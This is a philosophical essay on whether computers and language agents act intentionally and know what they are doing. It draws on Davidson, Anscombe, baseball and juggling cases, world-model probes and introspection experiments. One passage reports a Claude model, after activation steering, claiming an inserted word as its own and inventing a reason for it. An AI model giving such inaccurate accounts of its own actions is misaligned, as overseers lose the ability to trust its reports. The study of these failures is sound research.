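Chai and Railton think these capacities form a natural group because together they let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. A sponge larva has a low profile. It cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place on the reef to attach itself. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva or the vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited each is.

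The list is useful for comparing systems, but it sets no minimum profile for intentional action. Someone could accept that the vacuum cleaner has some of every capacity and still deny that it cleans the carpet on purpose. Chai and Railton say that more sophisticated agents also have capacities such as self-reflection, emotion and the ability to regulate themselves by norms. A sceptic might say that intentional action requires these.

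A system could also have all seven capacities and still work against itself. Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026) argues that accounts based on internal representations have overlooked this problem. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he holds back at one moment to protect his reputation and gorges himself the next, he may achieve neither goal, even if he calculated each decision carefully. He needs some way to keep the importance he gives each goal fairly stable.

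The intentional stance already requires coherence, because we could not predict a completely incoherent system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But someone who looks for goals inside a system might find two real ones that have never affected each other. Shea concludes that accounts that look for internal goals should add mechanisms for coherence to their conditions for agency. He regards this as another dimension along which systems can be more or less agentive, and thinks it matters more as the mechanisms for pursuing goals become more complex.

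He does not require perfect coherence, since people often undermine their own plans. This seems right, and it means that examples of a machine contradicting itself prove little. A better test would be whether anything in the system tends to reconcile conflicting goals. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, do include coherence in their account. They require actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires and to fit together rationally given the system's model of the world.

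### How a present language agent measures up

Critics often doubt that language models have beliefs. A model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and some critics say that it only produces text that is statistically likely to follow. List replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training a model to predict text might lead it to develop accurate internal representations of the world, because these would help it to predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that stayed stable across different prompts.

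*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more negative, finding no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers an argument that a model's words are really about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and external facts. The paper points out that even if this is true, it does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. This is a fair warning against confusing the two senses of "intentional". But Davidson's theory does not require a model to form its representations on purpose, and people don't form most of their beliefs on purpose either.

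The theory does require that beliefs and desires cause the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied something close to this. They gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a map of a small maze where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Across 3,194 decisions, they used the model's internal activity to estimate what it represented about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible state of the maze. They could then measure how far each move fell short of the best one, given these estimated beliefs and values.

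This shortfall averaged 0.467 when the model had to choose at once and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first, so reasoning brought its moves closer to the best moves given its estimated beliefs and values. The researchers could read the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a clearer representation of where it was. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was blocking its way and then tried to move into it.

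To find out what causes the choice, the researchers combined the map from one decision with the beginning of the model's reasoning from another. The model then gave an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the move that matched the map. The written reasoning therefore affects the model's choice. But a person given notes on a different decision would probably notice if they did not match her own position in the maze, whereas the model often followed them. Davidson's fourth condition seems to require more sensitivity to the situation than the model showed.

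Directly editing the model's internal activity did much less. One kind of edit, meant to steer the model towards a particular move, succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. Okcu and colleagues point out that the model may still have used the information there, since other edits might have worked. Their estimates of the model's values were also rough. When the model had four moves to choose from, the estimates predicted only 45 per cent of its moves in cases set aside for testing, so some of the measured shortfall may come from the estimates rather than from the model. Okcu and colleagues also say that their use of words such as "belief" is not evidence of intentionality.

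Other accounts are based more on how a system is built than on whether it has beliefs. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on the history it can access, the repertoire of behaviour it can adapt, and its environment. Its actions and goals must also change these three things. By this standard, they conclude that the best language models of 2024 were "not agents yet". They think engineers might create an agent by combining two systems from 2023. One was a set of simulated characters that stored memories and planned their days, and the other used a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments.

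Much of what they proposed has since become ordinary engineering. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the program around the model the "harness". The harness tracks the state of the task and may use feedback to adapt the agent's behavior. Chai and Railton say that most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. The 2024 verdict was about models, so it does not automatically apply to the agents that engineers now build around them. However, Chai and Railton also say that people still specify most of these agents' goals, while the agents work out the smaller goals along the way.

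The table shows how each account applies to an agent of this kind, such as one that repairs a website by running commands and reading the results.

| Account | What it requires | A present language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A belief and a pro-attitude that cause the action in the right way | Disputed: written reasoning affects the action, but the model may lack beliefs and desires |
| Belief-desire-intention | Commitments that pose problems, filter options and are tracked | Largely met within a task |
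| Dennett | Behaviour that we can usefully predict from beliefs and desires | Met |
| Butlin | For minimal agency, training that is sensitive to what outputs bring about | Met if training included reinforcement learning on tasks |
| Butlin | For acting for reasons, forward search using a model of the environment | Disputed: a written plan may or may not count as such a search |
| Räz | A mechanism that the system acquired by learning | Met by the model in training; disputed for its copies |
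| Chai and Railton | Seven capacities, in varying degrees | Met to some degree, with limited autonomy over goals |
| Shea | Mechanisms that keep goals from undermining one another | Disputed |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Actions and goals that both shape and depend on history, repertoire and environment | Met for actions if the agent has a lasting memory; mostly unmet for its main goals |

The weakest point in the case that the agent acts intentionally is that its main goal comes from someone else. This alone can't rule out intentional action, because a courier delivers a parcel intentionally even though his employer told him where to take it. But if we keep asking the courier why, he will eventually mention something he wants, such as his wages. If we ask the agent why it restarted the server, its answers lead back only to the user's request.

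A defender could reply that training has given the model a general tendency to do what users ask, and that this tendency is its pro-attitude. Davidson counts a sense of duty as a pro-attitude, and a dutiful person may do something simply because someone asked her to. The sceptic will say that she accepts the duty, whereas the model has only been trained to comply. The defender would then have to explain what accepting a duty involves and show that the model does it.

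## Does intentional action require practical knowledge?

The argument that computers lack an agent's knowledge of their own actions starts from the claim that anyone who does something intentionally has practical knowledge of doing it. If people or animals can act intentionally without such knowledge, a computer's lack of it doesn't show that it can't act intentionally. The claim can't be tested on computers, because whether they act at all is in dispute.

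In its strong form, the requirement is that someone who is intentionally doing A knows that she is doing A. Suppose a nurse is putting a needle into a patient's arm and can't tell whether she is hitting the vein. The strong form implies that if she hits it, she doesn't hit it intentionally. On weaker forms of the requirement, she needs only to do one of the following:

1. Know what she is doing under some description, such as "putting in a needle".
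2. Believe truly that she is hitting the vein.
3. Believe that she is likely to hit it.
4. Know how to hit it.

### The carbon copier

Davidson imagines a man pressing hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible copies at once with carbon paper between the sheets. The man does not know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. Davidson says that if he is producing ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

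If Davidson is right, the strong form and the requirement of true belief are both false. But the man does know that he is writing on a piece of paper, so the example is compatible with the claim that intentional action requires knowledge of what one is doing under some description.

Michael Thompson replies on Anscombe's behalf that the case is odd. Normally, the man would look through the sheets when he had finished, keep the good copies and write the page again for the rest. He would be making ten copies the whole time, and would know that he was, even while his first attempt was too faint. Davidson's man gets only one attempt, as if he were under "some strange mafia threat". Thompson likens his writing the page to buying a lottery ticket. Will Small similarly compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile, who could succeed only by luck.

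These comparisons assume that the copier's chances are very poor, but Davidson doesn't say how good they are. If the man has tried to press through ten sheets many times and usually managed it, his success owes a lot to skill. If he has never tried it, Thompson and Small have a point.

Campbell's view that practical knowledge involves intention instead of belief suggests another reply. The copier intends to make ten copies, so his lack of belief does not settle whether he knows that he is making them. But Campbell also adopts John Hyman's view that to know a fact is to be able to use it as a reason. If a colleague offered to make the tenth copy herself, the copier could not use the fact that he was already making it as a reason to decline, because he has no idea whether he is. By this test, he does not seem to know that he is making the tenth copy.

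### A hitter who usually fails

In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) give an example in which the agent clearly has control. A baseball batter often faces a ball travelling at 80 to 100 miles an hour. To get a base hit, he must strike it so that he can reach first base before the fielders can put him out. In 2003, Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official turns at bat, while the major league average was 26.3 per cent. Suppose Pujols intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and gets it through superb control.

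Shepherd and Carter think that Pujols gets the hit intentionally but does not know, as he swings, that he is getting it. His belief that he is getting a hit is true, but it could easily have been false. Many philosophers hold that knowledge must be "safe", meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. An action can be intentional even if it could easily have failed. Pujols's control explains why he gets more hits than other players, though it doesn't guarantee a hit on any particular swing.

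Shepherd and Carter argue that the strong form can't be defended just by denying that knowledge has to be safe, because Pujols would fall short by other standards too. His way of forming beliefs is right little more than a third of the time, which is too unreliable to give knowledge. He also can't rule out the obvious alternative, that he is hitting the ball to a fielder. They allow that he might sometimes know, for instance if he sees the pitch early and knows exactly how to deal with it.

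Their examples include ordinary people as well as famous athletes. Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and often fails. Rick tries to shave over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood, and sometimes succeeds. If they succeed through care and a deft touch, it is natural to say that they did what they meant to do.

A defender of the strong form could say that Pujols intentionally swings and only hopes for a hit. This seems roughly right for a golfer who gets a hole-in-one, which even a professional does only about once in 3,000 attempts, and Shepherd and Carter hesitate to call that intentional. But professionals sink a little over half of their eight-foot putts. If a golfer studies the slope, chooses a line and sends the ball along it into the hole, it is hard to believe that she didn't sink the putt on purpose. A defender can keep the strong form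 by denying that she did, but must then accept that people do much less intentionally than we normally suppose.

Juan Piñeros Glasscock argues against the strong form in another way. He imagines Sisyphus cleaning a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At first Sisyphus knows that he is intentionally cleaning the floor, but by the end he is just moving dirty water around. If his knowledge at one moment is safe, he must still be cleaning intentionally a moment later. If the strong form is true, he must then know that he is, so he must still be cleaning a moment after that. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that he is still cleaning the floor at the end, which is false.

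Shepherd and Carter agree with the conclusion but see a weakness in the Sisyphus example. Sisyphus gradually loses control over whether the floor gets clean, so a critic can deny that he is still acting intentionally when he no longer knows what he is doing. Pujols, by contrast, has the same control whether his swing succeeds or fails.

### Whether a practical kind of knowledge helps

An Anscombean may object that safety is a condition on speculative knowledge, like the detective's, and not on practical knowledge, like the shopper's. So perhaps Pujols has practical knowledge that he is getting a hit, even though he would not have speculative knowledge of it.

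This would be easy to defend on Teichman's reading of Anscombe, on which practical knowledge is the same whether or not the agent succeeds. But that reading implies that Pujols knows he is getting a hit even when he is about to miss the ball.

Small connects the agent's knowledge more closely with success. On his view, someone who knows what she is doing knows that it will be no accident if she succeeds and that it will be "some accident" if she doesn't. This fits a person walking across an empty room, who will get to the other side unless something unusual happens, but it doesn't fit Pujols, who can be out without anything unusual happening.

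Kim Frost treats practical knowledge as a capacity that people can exercise perfectly or imperfectly. Someone who makes a mistake still has the capacity, just as salt stays soluble when it is dry. But Shepherd and Carter point out that people can fail without making any mistake. The baseball hitter Albert Pujols, for example, might do everything right and still have a fielder catch the ball.

They seem right that appealing to practical knowledge does not save the strong form. If practical knowledge is knowledge of what is happening, it can't match the facts merely by luck, and in difficult tasks the result of what a person does usually depends partly on luck. A theory could drop the condition about luck, but its defenders would then need to explain why the agent's state still counts as knowledge.

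Carlotta Pavese suggests that to act intentionally, an agent only needs to know that the means they are using are likely enough to succeed. How likely is enough can depend on the task. This would explain how an archer can hit a target intentionally even when a gust of wind could easily have spoiled the shot, since he knows that shooting as he does is likely to work in normal conditions.

Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who has a 50 per cent chance of making a certain shot but thinks it is closer to 25 per cent. If she scores, she plausibly does so intentionally, although her belief about her chances is false. Pavese could answer that one chance in four is enough for a difficult shot, given that Pujols gets a hit only a little more than one time in three. Ticha would then be right that her chance was good enough, even though she had the number wrong.

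But suppose Ticha is more pessimistic. She thinks she has one chance in a hundred and shoots only because time is running out. Her skill is unchanged, and if the ball goes in, she still seems to have scored on purpose. So she doesn't have to believe success is likely. Schwenkler suggests that she must at least think there is some chance of it. This seems close to the truth, but there are difficult cases. For example, a patient who is certain her arm is paralysed might try to raise it because her doctor asks her to, and be astonished when it goes up.

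### Practical knowledge that depends on perception

Schwenkler also rejects the strong form, using two variations on Anscombe's man at the pump. In the first, the pipe to the house is unreliable but happens to be working today. In the second, two pumps look the same, and the man happens to have noticed only the one that supplies the house. In both cases, he is filling the supply as he intends to, but he could so easily have been wrong that he doesn't know he is filling it.

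Schwenkler still requires the man to think of his pumping as a way of filling the supply, and to be ready to change what he is doing if he learns that the water is going elsewhere. The man's thought is practical because it guides what he does, even though it falls short of knowledge.

Understanding how the parts of an action fit together may matter more for agents than knowing each description of the action. *Practical understanding* defends a view like this, using the case of someone who forgets her overall goal while acting. For example, a woman might go to the shed for a ladder and forget why she is there. She still knows that she is looking round the shed, but she can no longer use her purpose to decide what to pick up. So an agent can know what she is doing under a single narrow description and still have lost track of the action as a whole.

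When people do have practical knowledge, Schwenkler thinks they sometimes get it by looking. Suppose the man knows that the pipe often breaks, but has a device that shows how much poison is in the house's water. As he pumps, he sees the level rising and so knows that he is replenishing the supply. If the level stopped rising, he would check the pipe or try the other pump. His knowledge rests on perception, but it is practical because he uses it to carry out what he intends.

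Anscombe thought that someone at work has practical knowledge of what she is doing and separate, speculative knowledge of what is happening to her materials. But the man at the pump can't know that he is filling the supply unless he knows that the water is getting there. Schwenkler's account explains this better. It also answers Thompson's point that the copier needs to look only when he wants to know what he has finished. The man with the device looks to find out what he is doing now.

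The man at the pump is in the shopper's position, while a guard who watched the same display would be in the detective's. Schwenkler suggests that we could still call the man's knowledge non-observational if we mean that he is not a mere observer of what he does.

In *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2019 guide to *Intention*, Schwenkler again argues that knowledge of one's action is not a strict requirement. According to Shepherd and Carter, he thinks that the exceptions are "decidedly unusual" and that action with self-knowledge remains the standard case. They think the exceptions are common, and the examples of Beth's eggs and Rick's shaving support their view. But even if Schwenkler is right that the exceptions are rare, this would not help a sceptic about machines much. Just as a cat without a tail is still a cat, an agent without knowledge of its action might be unusual and still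 be an agent.

### What know-how contributes

In *I Do What Happens*, O'Connell (2020) wants to preserve Anscombe's idea that practical knowledge is non-observational. He argues that two recent accounts inspired by her fail to both keep this idea and explain how practical knowledge can be productive (can help bring about the action known). His solution is to give know-how, or skill, a role in practical knowledge.

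This view is attractive because know-how connects a thought about what to write with the words that appear. Anscombe can write "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut because she knows how to form the letters. A child who has never learned to write could have the same thought about what to put on the board, and want to put it there, but she would produce a scribble.

However, an agent cannot always tell from her know-how whether she is succeeding. The man at the pump may be an expert at pumping and still not know whether there is a hole in the pipe round the corner. An agent can rely on skill to produce the result and on perception to find out whether it is happening, so O'Connell's emphasis on skill and Schwenkler's emphasis on perception are easier to combine than their disagreement about observation might suggest.

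### Learning to juggle

Requiring know-how avoids the problem of Pujols, who knows how to hit a baseball as well as anyone, but it has more trouble with beginners. Suppose a woman is teaching herself to juggle three balls. She drops the third ball, then tries a higher throw, then a slower one. After an hour, she makes six catches in a row but isn't sure what she did differently.

She is obviously doing something on purpose, but three plausible claims about her can't all be true:

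1. While she is learning how to juggle, she does not yet know how to juggle.
2. She sometimes juggles intentionally while she is learning.
3. Nobody can juggle intentionally without knowing how to juggle.

One solution is to deny that the learner juggles intentionally at this stage. She intentionally throws and catches balls to learn, and her first six catches are a lucky result. Small distinguishes intending to do something from merely aspiring to do it. He holds that an agent who lacks enough control can only aspire, so the learner at first only aspires to juggle.

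This is plausible for the first success but not for every later success before she has mastered the skill. By the next day, she might manage six catches in four out of ten attempts. She is still learning, but she has some control, and her successes are no longer just luck. It is better to say that know-how comes in degrees, and that a learner can have enough of it to do something intentionally before we can say without qualification that she knows how to do it.

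How reliably someone must succeed depends on the task. Shepherd and Carter note that someone who falls off a bicycle four times in ten plausibly can't ride one, but a batter who got a hit four times in ten would be extraordinary. There may be no exact point at which the learner begins to juggle on purpose, just as there is none at which she becomes good at it.

The learner also counts against the strong form. Halfway through a good run, she may be juggling intentionally without knowing whether she is about to drop the balls, or even whether she is juggling yet. But she knows that she is throwing balls and trying to keep them in the air. She also has to think she might succeed, or it would be hard to explain why she keeps adjusting her throws.

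Even if intentional action requires know-how, someone learning to juggle can try before she knows how to juggle. She needs only to know how to do something that serves as an attempt, such as tossing a ball from one hand to the other. She learned to do that earlier through even simpler movements, and this learning began with movements she made as an infant that were not yet intentional.

### Infants and animals

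Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects to starting a theory of agency from human intentional action, because this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. If we start from a person who can explain her reasons, we can list what a cat lacks, but we still haven't explained what makes the cat's pounce something the cat does.

Pacherie had a similar thought as a doctoral student. She recalls in *Conversation with Elisabeth Pacherie* (Derchi, 2019) that philosophers were trying to explain intentionality in scientific terms by looking at states such as beliefs. She thought it would probably be better to begin with more basic forms of intentionality, such as those involved in perception and movement.

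The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. Many people would call such behaviour purposeful, but it may not be intentional in a sense that involves reasons and practical reasoning. The entry describes proposals that an animal can represent a goal in the form of a movement, a perception or something like a map, without having a thought it could put into words.

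Experiments with rats provide evidence that some animals do more than react. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. Some rats then stop pressing the lever, so they seem to have been pressing it for the food. Rats with a great deal of training keep pressing, as if seeing the lever were now enough to trigger the movement.

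It would be hard to show that a rat of the first kind knows, in Anscombe's sense, that it is pressing a lever to get food. The same is true of infants. *What senses of agency can infants have?* argues that it is a mistake to ask simply when infants begin to feel that they are doing things, since this feeling includes several kinds of experience. An infant might experience acting without experiencing willing something, because the two require different capacities for representation. In *Intentional joint agency*, Pacherie points out that children also seem to cooperate intentionally before they can have the complicated thoughts about other minds that most theories of shared intention require.

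Davidson denied that a creature without language could be an intentional agent, so he could set these examples aside. But this is of limited use to a sceptic about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that beings incapable of intentional action can apparently still show genuine agency. If rats are such beings, proving that computers can't act intentionally would not prove that computers lack the kind of agency rats have. If rats do act intentionally, any knowledge that intentional action requires must be simple enough for a rat to have.

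### What each surviving form would demand of a computer

A sceptic about computer agency can accept the Pujols case by weakening the first premise of her argument. Pujols doesn't know that he is getting a hit, but he does know that he is swinging a bat, so she can say that anyone who acts intentionally has practical knowledge of what they are doing under some description. If computers have no practical knowledge of anything they do, it still follows that they never act intentionally. None of the human cases refutes this weaker premise, though Shepherd and Carter point out that philosophers still have to test it on habits and very fast reactions.

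To meet this form of the requirement, a computer would have to know at least one thing it was doing and use that knowledge to guide what it did. It would not have to know that its whole task would succeed. If Schwenkler is right, it could also get this knowledge from a sensor or from the output of a command, as the man at the pump gets his from the device. So the sceptic can't dismiss a computer's records of its results merely because they come from observation. She has to show that the computer isn't using them to carry out an intention of its own.

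Schwenkler's own requirement is weaker in that the computer's conception of its action need not amount to knowledge, but stronger in that this conception must connect what the computer is doing with its purpose in doing it. A navigation program that stored "turning left" and nothing about its destination would not meet this requirement.

A computer that had beliefs could easily meet the requirement that an agent think success possible. A program might estimate that a route had a 2 per cent chance of being open and take it because every other route was closed. If the estimate were a belief, it would satisfy the requirement.

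Know-how would require control that holds up when conditions change. Engineers can test a robot for this by moving the cup it has to pick up, changing the lighting and counting how often it succeeds. The robot would not need to know anything about itself to pass. But know-how is at most one requirement for intentional action, so passing would not show that the robot picked up the cup on purpose.

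The animal examples suggest a different test, in which a computer would have to stop doing something when the result was no longer worth having, as some of the rats did, without first having to fail repeatedly. A robot that plans ahead could do this if someone changed the value it placed on the result. The rat stops because it is full, whereas the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the goals of present AI systems as imposed by their designers.

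## Can a computer know its surroundings and what it is doing in them?

Suppose a coding agent reports that it is running a program's tests. The report could be false because the agent is wrong about its surroundings (the tests are in another folder) or about what it is doing (the command it sent only lists the tests). Researchers have run experiments that bear on whether computers can have either kind of knowledge.

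A true report isn't always evidence of knowledge. It may be merely fluent, if the system would have produced the same words whatever the facts were. It may reflect reliable prediction, if the words match the facts under tested conditions. A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, will attribute knowledge to a system when it can use the same information for many purposes. A follower of Anscombe can accept this for knowledge of one's surroundings, but she holds that knowledge of one's own action also requires that what an agent takes itself to be doing set a standard for its behaviour.

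### Whether a network keeps track of the board

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Researchers have trained networks on written records of games to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, without a picture of the board. A network might do this by picking up patterns in the lists. It might also keep track of where the discs are, in which case researchers would say it has a "world model".

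One way to find out is to train a much simpler program, called a probe, to read the board from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the moves. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the board, but the network may not be using it, just as a tree's rings contain information about past rainfall that the tree never uses. To check whether it does, researchers can alter the activations, for example to turn a white disc black, and see whether the network now predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board.

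Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether what a network has learned carries over to new tasks. They call their method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. For Othello it works as follows:

1. Label each board 0 or 1 at random.
2. Give the trained network a small set of move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to, and train it a little further on them.
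3. Record the labels it then gives to new move lists.
4. Repeat many times with fresh random labels.

The labels are random, so no label for an unseen board is correct. But different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should give those lists the same label. Let φ(x) be the board that list x leads to, and m(x) the label the network gives it. One score measures how often m(x) = m(y) when φ(x) = φ(y). The other measures how often m(x) ≠ m(y) when φ(x) ≠ φ(y), so a network that gives every list the same label scores poorly on it. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative model.

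Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. After training on Othello games, each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training raised the other four networks' scores on the first measure but lowered all five networks' scores on the second.

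The researchers then trained one of the networks to write out the whole board. It often put discs in the wrong places, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. Bickhard might welcome this result, since he thinks the most basic representations indicate what can be done next. However, someone who could see the board could also say who had more discs, and the networks that did worse on the probe also did worse when trained to answer questions like that. So the networks reliably predict legal moves, but their knowledge of the board is at best very partial.

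The same team trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions fitted no sensible law. The team found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the distance between the planet and the sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traced this failure partly to how many past positions a network receives. Given a long record of positions, a transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When the researchers cut the record to two positions, it computed gravitational forces internally. So a network can learn a model of the forces by training to predict, but accurate predictions do not show that it has learned one.

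An agent can usually do without such laws. Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing about gravity, and the man at the pump needs to know that the handle works the pump, but not how suction works. The Othello result is more damaging, because the number of discs on a board is an ordinary fact about what is there.

A language agent can also inspect its surroundings. It doesn't need an internal map of a folder if it can list the files, just as Schwenkler's man at the pump can read his poison gauge. A good test would be to move a file halfway through a task and see whether the agent checks again before relying on what it read earlier.

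What the agent finds must also affect what it does. The language model reported a wall in its maze and then tried to move into it. A functionalist could say that the model had the information but failed to use it. A follower of Anscombe would add that the model can hardly have understood its move as a way of getting anywhere.

### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in a particular way, such as preferring risky choices, and then asked them about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "risk-seeking". The model had learned this habit only from examples, so its answer reflected what this particular model had learned to do and was not just fluent text.

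Plunkett and colleagues extended this work by training two OpenAI models to make choices according to randomly generated weights. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might have to count size twice as heavily as rent. The models could then state their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such answers may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a choice as the model makes it.

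Lindsey describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model the risky habit by adding only a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations, and the model could still describe the habit. An even simpler explanation could therefore be that one pattern pushes a model towards both risky choices and words about risk, without the model drawing any conclusion about itself.

Researchers have also asked whether a model knows things about itself that others could not easily discover. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data to predict it. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites later work on judgments about language, in which similarity between models largely explained this kind of advantage. Similarly, a woman may be able to predict her twin's order in a restaurant because they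 have the same tastes, and she may predict her own order in the same way.

A functionalist could reasonably say that the risk-seeking model knows something about its own disposition. A follower of Anscombe could agree but say it is the wrong kind of knowledge. A man may know from his repeated fines that he tends to drive too fast, yet not notice that he is speeding now. If he describes himself as a cautious driver, his mistake is in the description, and he should correct it as the detective corrects his list.

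### A word put into the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests for something closer to knowledge of a particular action. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

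The model could have identified the word as an accident from the text alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether its answer also depended on its earlier internal state, Lindsey recorded the activations of a model that was about to write about bread. He added them to the activations for the sentence, leaving the visible text unchanged. This made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. Its responses sometimes described the word as intended and included a made-up reason why bread had come to mind.

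Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect as adding the pattern for the inserted word. The pattern also had to come before the reply. When he added it only to the later question about whether the word was an accident, the model still disowned the word.

The model's claim in these trials was false, because it had never chosen "bread". But the way it went wrong suggests that it was judging the reply partly by a state it had been in beforehand. A functionalist will notice that this state seems to play two roles that a person's intention to press Button A also plays. It is probably part of what normally produces the word, since Lindsey took it from cases in which the model was about to talk about the word, and it affects whether the model later claims the word as its own.

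A follower of Anscombe would reply that the model was only judging, after the fact and from internal evidence, where a word had come from. When the man at the machine realises that he has pressed Button B, he has a reason to press Button A. Lindsey's model had nothing to correct, because it only had to answer a question about the past.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked more closely at how such a judgment works in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. When they sampled 50 answers to prompts like this, the model tended to choose the same subject, so it seemed to settle on one before writing its first word. In some trials they started the answer themselves with "Haggis is", and the model could often report afterwards that someone else had written those words.

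They then replaced the activations the model had stored for the question with those from a prompt that asked about haggis, and the model classified the opening as its own. Before the swap, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subjects, including food and sport. Afterward, the probability was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model classify answers it had written freely as prefilled in all eight subjects they tried, provided they made the swap at the right moment.

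The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. It could still know what it is doing, because people often describe what they are doing only when someone asks. It matters more whether the stored subject was guiding the answer all along. There is some evidence that it was, since the model's predictions of its next words became less certain when the opening departed from the subject it would have chosen.

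This is better evidence of something like an intention than the bread experiment, because the stored state appears to affect how the model continues as well as what it reports. But Lindsey worked on both studies, so the later one is not independent confirmation. G. and Lindsey also didn't test the model on long tasks, where its own words alternate with files and the output of commands.

### What other researchers found

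Most attempts to repeat Lindsey's work concern a different experiment, in which he told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in up to 54 per cent of its usable answers, depending on where in the network they made it, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but do not reliably detect what it is.

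Some of Qwen's positive answers were clearly worthless. At one setting, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at that setting, because Qwen answered yes more often when they asked about an inserted thought.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are detecting changes to their own states. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently reported an inserted thought in these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was the cause, they did not reliably distinguish these trials from those with altered activations. The models may simply respond to anything unusual, whether it is in the prompt or in their activations.

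This objection is weaker against the bread experiment, which Singh and colleagues did not test. The pattern for an unrelated word should have been at least as unusual for the model as the pattern for "bread", but the "bread" pattern was the one that made the model accept the word.

Other studies suggest that models can detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signals of an insertion in Qwen-32B even though the model denied it in its answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which a little extra training enabled models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of insertions and name 71.2 per cent of the concepts correctly, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may give a model a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability.

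*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses the question more directly by changing a model's hidden states at one position while keeping the visible text the same. It identifies components that influence whether the model reports a change and what location it reports. For a functionalist, this is the right sort of evidence because it connects a report to the mechanism that produced it.

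These results seem to show that at least some models, under some conditions, do more than produce fluent reports about themselves, but they do not yet show reliable self-knowledge. A follower of Anscombe could also argue that the results have little to do with action, because detecting an inserted thought is more like noticing a twinge in one's knee than like knowing that one is pumping water. On this view, even a perfect score would not show that a model knew what it was doing.

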